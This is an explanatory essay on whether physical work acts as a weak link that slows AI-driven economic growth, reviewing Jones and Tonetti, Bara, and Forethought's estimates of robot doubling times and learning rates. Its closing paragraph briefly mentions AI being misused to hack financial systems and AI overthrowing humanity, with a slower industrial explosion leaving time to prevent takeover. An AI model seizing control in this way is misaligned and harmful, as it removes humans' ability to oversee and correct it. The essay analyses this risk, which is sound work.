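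The historical estimates behind the simulations are also fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how much of each task machines had done in past years. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines in American business drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. Bayesian Investor, the blogger who reported the lower elasticity, gives one possible reason for the disagreement in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger accepts most of the model but expects general-purpose robots to match human workers by about 2030. Human labour would then no longer be the weak link, so the elasticity would matter much less. On that assumption,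 the blogger expects the economy to grow by at least 30% a year by 2040, with energy among the remaining limits.

The logic is right, but the date has little support. Bayesian Investor says that robot software already learns about as well as people do, mainly needs more data and computing power, and is no longer the main obstacle. Epoch AI's review of robot tasks found the opposite, since robots still struggle to apply their skills in new places and to new objects. The post also extrapolates from the growing length of computer tasks that AI can complete, which is weak evidence about physical work.

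The post makes a better point when it says that growth may not require automating every job. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep for decades, including caring for a confused patient at night, rewiring an old building and playing professional sport. An economy could build mines, power plants and factories very quickly without automating sport, but it would still need electricians unless it avoided old buildings altogether. How long weak links hold back growth therefore depends on which tasks remain unautomated, as well as how many.

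### An example of the gap in years

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives a numerical example in which AI automates cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as picking up a cup, can require far more computing than tasks they find hard, such as mathematics.

The example has a workforce that supplies a billion hours a year. Bara assumes that replacing an hour of cognitive work takes 10^14 computing operations and an hour of physical work takes 10^21. The economy starts with 10^22 operations a year, and this total grows at a continuous rate of 0.2, or about 22% a year. Replacing the whole workforce in cognitive work would take 10^23 operations, ten times the starting total:

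ln(10) / 0.2 ≈ 11.5 years

Replacing it in physical work would take 10^30 operations, or 100 million times the starting total:

ln(10^8) / 0.2 ≈ 92 years

These dates depend entirely on the assumed numbers. If computing grew 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for sales of AI chips, the wait would be 2.5 years for cognitive work and 20 years for physical work. The starting total also appears to be in the wrong units. Bara cites an estimate of world AI computing capacity of 10^22 operations per second, then uses the same number for a whole year, which has about 32 million seconds. With that total corrected and Bara's other assumptions unchanged, the economy could automate cognitive work immediately and physical work in under six years.

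Bara's example doesn't support slow growth either, because it assumes an elasticity of 1 between cognitive and physical work. Once AI has taken over cognitive work, output grows half as fast as computing, or about 10% a year, even while people do all the physical work. They also keep half of all income during that time. The example shows that a gap could preserve the value of human labour, but it is almost no help in estimating how long the gap would last.

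### Directing human workers

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that abundant cognitive labour would speed up physical work. It describes a feedback loop in which automated factories and robots build more and better factories and robots. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

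Forethought agrees that this industrial explosion would start after an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, because cognitive tasks have far more training data than physical ones and AI research involves less varied tasks than the physical economy. The industrial explosion would also be slower at first. AI chips double their performance per dollar about every two years and algorithms double their efficiency in a year or less, while Forethought thinks robot technology takes one to four years to double its efficiency. Building a robot also takes much longer than copying a model.

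However, physical output could rise before the robots arrive if AI told workers what to do. Workers could wear cameras and microphones, and AI could use the recordings to advise each person, redesign a factory's procedures and coordinate large projects. Forethought estimates the possible gain by multiplying three factors.

| Source of the gain | Increase in physical output | Basis |
|---|---|---|
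| More productive workers | About 2-fold | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | About 3-fold | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2-fold | People leave cognitive jobs for manual ones |
| Combined | About 10-fold | The product, rounded down from 12 |

In the simple two-sector example, a tenfold rise in physical production would lift the ceiling on output from 2 to 20, and even a doubling would lift it to 4. The claim that physical work limits growth is therefore much weaker if AI can make human workers more productive.

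But tenfold is probably too high. Top firms may be productive partly because they employ the best workers, so multiplying the first two factors counts some of the same advantage twice. Top firms may also have better machines or make more valuable products, advantages that competitors couldn't get from advice alone. Ten times as much physical output would also need roughly ten times as much steel, cement and other material, unless firms used much less per product. If each factor were only 1.5, the combined gain would be 3.4-fold.

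The change could also take a long time. AI-directed labour needs no new robots, but firms would have to reorganise almost everything their workers do, and most have not done that even in offices. Forethought accepts that the speed would depend on regulation and how well people adapt. Workers might refuse to wear a camera all day, particularly if the recordings would help train their replacements.

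### How fast robots could multiply

The next stage would be factories that run without human labour and can build more factories. A network of machines could do this together, with some making parts for the machines that make other machines, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Forethought measures the speed of this process by how long the number of robots takes to double. The latest doubling took about six years.

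Forethought estimates how quickly the number of robots could double if AI controlled them as well as people control their bodies. Its first estimate uses the accounts of American manufacturers, an approach it credits Constantin Arnscheidt and Damon Binder with suggesting. In 2022 manufacturers used about $2.10 of machines, buildings and other physical capital for each dollar of value they added. If they had put all that value into new capital, their stock of capital would have doubled in about two years. Forethought thinks AI could make the same equipment two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

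This calculation assumes that the economy devotes almost all its output to expansion. In practice, manufacturers have to pay workers and suppliers of capital, who spend much of the money on other things. If half the value went elsewhere, the doubling time would be twice as long. Forethought does allow for two other problems, that large factories often take more than a year to build and that human labour makes up roughly half the cost of new capital, but it expects automated factories to make up for them by running day and night.

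Its other method estimates how soon a humanoid could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would repay a construction cost of $100,000 in five months. Building new factories that quickly would be much more expensive than renting space in existing ones, so Forethought lengthens the estimate to one to two years. It then halves the result because AI would also do the cognitive work of making the robot.

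Forethought rightly gives this method less weight. No humanoid can yet do most physical jobs as well as a person, let alone twice as well. Pay for manual work would also fall as robots multiplied, which would reduce the value of each robot's work but make robots cheaper to build. Together, the calculations suggest that one year is possible under favourable assumptions. Forethought gives about a year in one place and "a few years" in another. It notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in number about every two years at times of high demand.

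Epoch AI's more conservative study of robot production assumes that people still do the engineering and much of the other work, so its estimates describe how the loop might begin, not how fast it could eventually run.

### What the learning rates measure

Robots would multiply faster if they became cheaper to make. If the same factories could build twice as many robots with the same effort, the doubling time would halve. Forethought therefore collects estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve. The table adds the equivalent learning rate and what the estimates appear to measure.

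| Sector | Doublings needed to halve cost | Equivalent learning rate | What the estimate appears to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% | Cost against cumulative production |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% | Cost against cumulative production |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% | Cost against cumulative production |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% | Cost against cumulative production |
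| Whole economy | 3 | 21% | Progress against research effort |
| Moore's law | 0.2 | 97% | Progress against research effort |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% | Progress against research effort |
| Robots | 1 | 50% | ARK's estimate, without published data |

The chemicals, hardware, energy and electrical figures come from Nagy and colleagues' study of 62 technologies, so they are true learning rates. The figures for the whole economy, Moore's law and agriculture come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who studied how much research it takes to keep technology improving. The doublings in these figures are probably of research effort, which can grow much faster or slower than production. If the Moore's law figure were a learning rate, chips would become 97% cheaper with each doubling of output, but DRAM memory chips had a learning rate of only 38%.

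Forethought concludes that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before the doubling time halved. ARK's 50% learning rate for robots is too high, but the 33–42% implied by thirty years of robot-arm prices still falls inside that range, since it halves the price in 1.3 to 1.7 doublings. Humanoids look worse, needing about six doublings at the 11% learning rate for Unitree's average prices and nearly ten at the 7% rate for its unit costs. However, those rates come from one company over a short period and depend on what counts as experience.

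### From learning rates to years

Suppose that robots take a year to double at first and that every three doublings halve the doubling time. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. The total time, however many doublings follow, approaches

3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...) = 6 years

If the first doubling takes six years, as the latest one did, the total is 36 years. The number of robots would become infinite by the end of either period, so some physical limit must intervene by then at the latest.

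Costs would actually fall a little with each doubling instead of suddenly after every third one. Each doubling would then take a fraction L less time than the one before, where L is the learning rate, and the total would be

total time = first doubling time / L

That gives 4.8 years instead of 6 for the one-year start, and 29 years instead of 36 for the six-year start. The next table uses this smoother version to show how long a million robots would take to become a billion, which requires ten doublings.

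| Learning rate | Example with that rate | First doubling takes 1 year | First doubling takes 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ARK's estimate for robot arms | 2.0 years | 12 years |
| 37% | Hesai's lidars | 2.7 years | 16 years |
| 21% | Three doublings to halve cost | 4.4 years | 26 years |
| 11% | Unitree's humanoids, by price | 6.3 years | 38 years |
| 7% | Unitree's humanoids, by cost | 7.4 years | 44 years |
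| 0% | No learning | 10 years | 60 years |

The first doubling time matters more than the learning rate across most of this range. Reducing it from six years to one cuts the wait to a sixth at any learning rate, while raising the learning rate from 7% to 21% shortens the wait by only about 40%. For forecasting when an industrial explosion could happen, it is therefore most useful to know how fast robots first double once they can do most physical work. Past price declines are much less useful for estimating that than information about factories, parts and permits.

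Physical limits would eventually stop the process, but they may be far away. Forethought estimates that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10^14 humanoids if each used as much energy as a human body. That is a billion times the roughly 100,000 humanoids that manufacturers had built, or about 30 doublings. If cost and doubling time both halved with every three doublings, a one-year doubling time would fall to around nine hours by then.

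Forethought uses animals to check whether anything so fast is possible. Rats can double in number in about six weeks under good conditions, and fruit flies can do so in days. Forethought therefore treats doubling in days or weeks as a reasonable upper bound on speed, perhaps reached with tiny machines that assemble things atom by atom. Animals show that complex physical systems can copy themselves quickly, but unlike robot makers, they don't have to smelt steel or etch computer chips.

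### Whether the curves would hold

Experience curves might flatten before robots become cheap enough to multiply this fast. Kording and Marinescu note that household appliance prices usually fall rapidly at first and then more slowly. Robot arm prices may have followed the same pattern, since they fell by at most a quarter during the latest doubling of the stock. Materials and energy also set a minimum cost that production experience can't remove.

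One slow part of the supply chain could greatly slow growth in the number of robots. Suppose half the time needed to double that number never shrinks, perhaps because mines or power plants take a fixed time to build, while the other half shrinks by 21% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, going from a million robots to a billion would take about 7 years instead of 4.4, and the doubling time could never fall below six months. Forethought acknowledges that a single kind of equipment with a poor learning rate could limit the whole process if nothing could replace it. That equipment would then be the weak link, rather than human labour.

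Better designers could make the curves steeper instead. In the American wartime data, about half the fall in costs came from something other than production experience. AI engineers could add to that part of the decline by designing better motors, gears and factory layouts, without waiting for more robots to be built. Research can have a large effect, since better algorithms seem to have lowered the prices of language models more than better chips did.

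Hardware is harder to improve this way because someone has to build and test each new design. A simulation can rule out a bad gearbox in minutes, but showing that a good one survives millions of movements takes longer. AI systems that design hardware could therefore help a lot with parts that are easy to simulate, and much less with parts that fail in unexpected ways. There is no reliable evidence yet on which effect would be stronger, so the curve could be much flatter or much steeper.

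### AI research could accelerate first

AI research depends much less on physical work than most of the economy does. Researchers write code, run it on chips in a data centre and study the results, all of which AI could in principle do. The field is also a small part of the economy, so its output could double many times without GDP doubling. A capability takeoff could therefore begin before physical work limits growth and before robots start to multiply.

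A gap between cognitive and physical automation would allow AI research to run ahead of the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti's simulations of a slow takeoff provide little evidence about this possibility because their model rules it out. In the model, new ideas are made from the same goods and services as everything else, so a single process automates both research and production.

AI research has weak links too, most obviously chips. If research depended equally on thinking and experiments, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, then with a fixed supply of chips, unlimited AI researchers would at most double its pace. But the chip supply is growing much faster than most physical inputs. At the 2.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates for chip sales, the ceiling on research would rise far faster than the ceiling on the wider economy, which rises by a few per cent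 a year as machines and buildings accumulate. Laboratories could also find algorithms that need fewer chips for each experiment.

Growth in the chip supply can't continue at that rate indefinitely. It depends on spending that has risen much faster than the economy, and on chip factories and power plants that take years to build. An industrial explosion could remove this limit by rapidly expanding the supply of energy and computing, which would speed up AI research. Until then, AI developers would have to rely more on better algorithms, and nobody knows how much algorithms can improve without larger experiments.

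People may also remain a weak link in research. Jones points out in a working paper that computers can do calculations almost instantly, but people still decide which calculations to do and which hypotheses to test. If AI learns to make those decisions well, this limit disappears even if robots do not improve.

Progress in other sciences would depend more on laboratories. An AI system could propose thousands of new drugs or battery materials in a day, but someone would have to make and test them. Forethought expects that some technologies won't accelerate until an industrial explosion provides the equipment for enough experiments. Robotics partly shares this constraint, because robots need experience of real objects and places. A very capable AI could be excellent at software design and mathematics while the robots it would need to have a large physical effect were still learning tasks such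 as tidying a kitchen.

AI might cause harm before physical work is automated. Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damaging a single link can be enough to disrupt a whole system. Someone could use an AI that was better than any human at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI had made the economy much larger. But Forethought notes that many of the ways AI might overthrow humanity require control of new physical infrastructure, so a slower industrial explosion would leave people more time to prevent a takeover.
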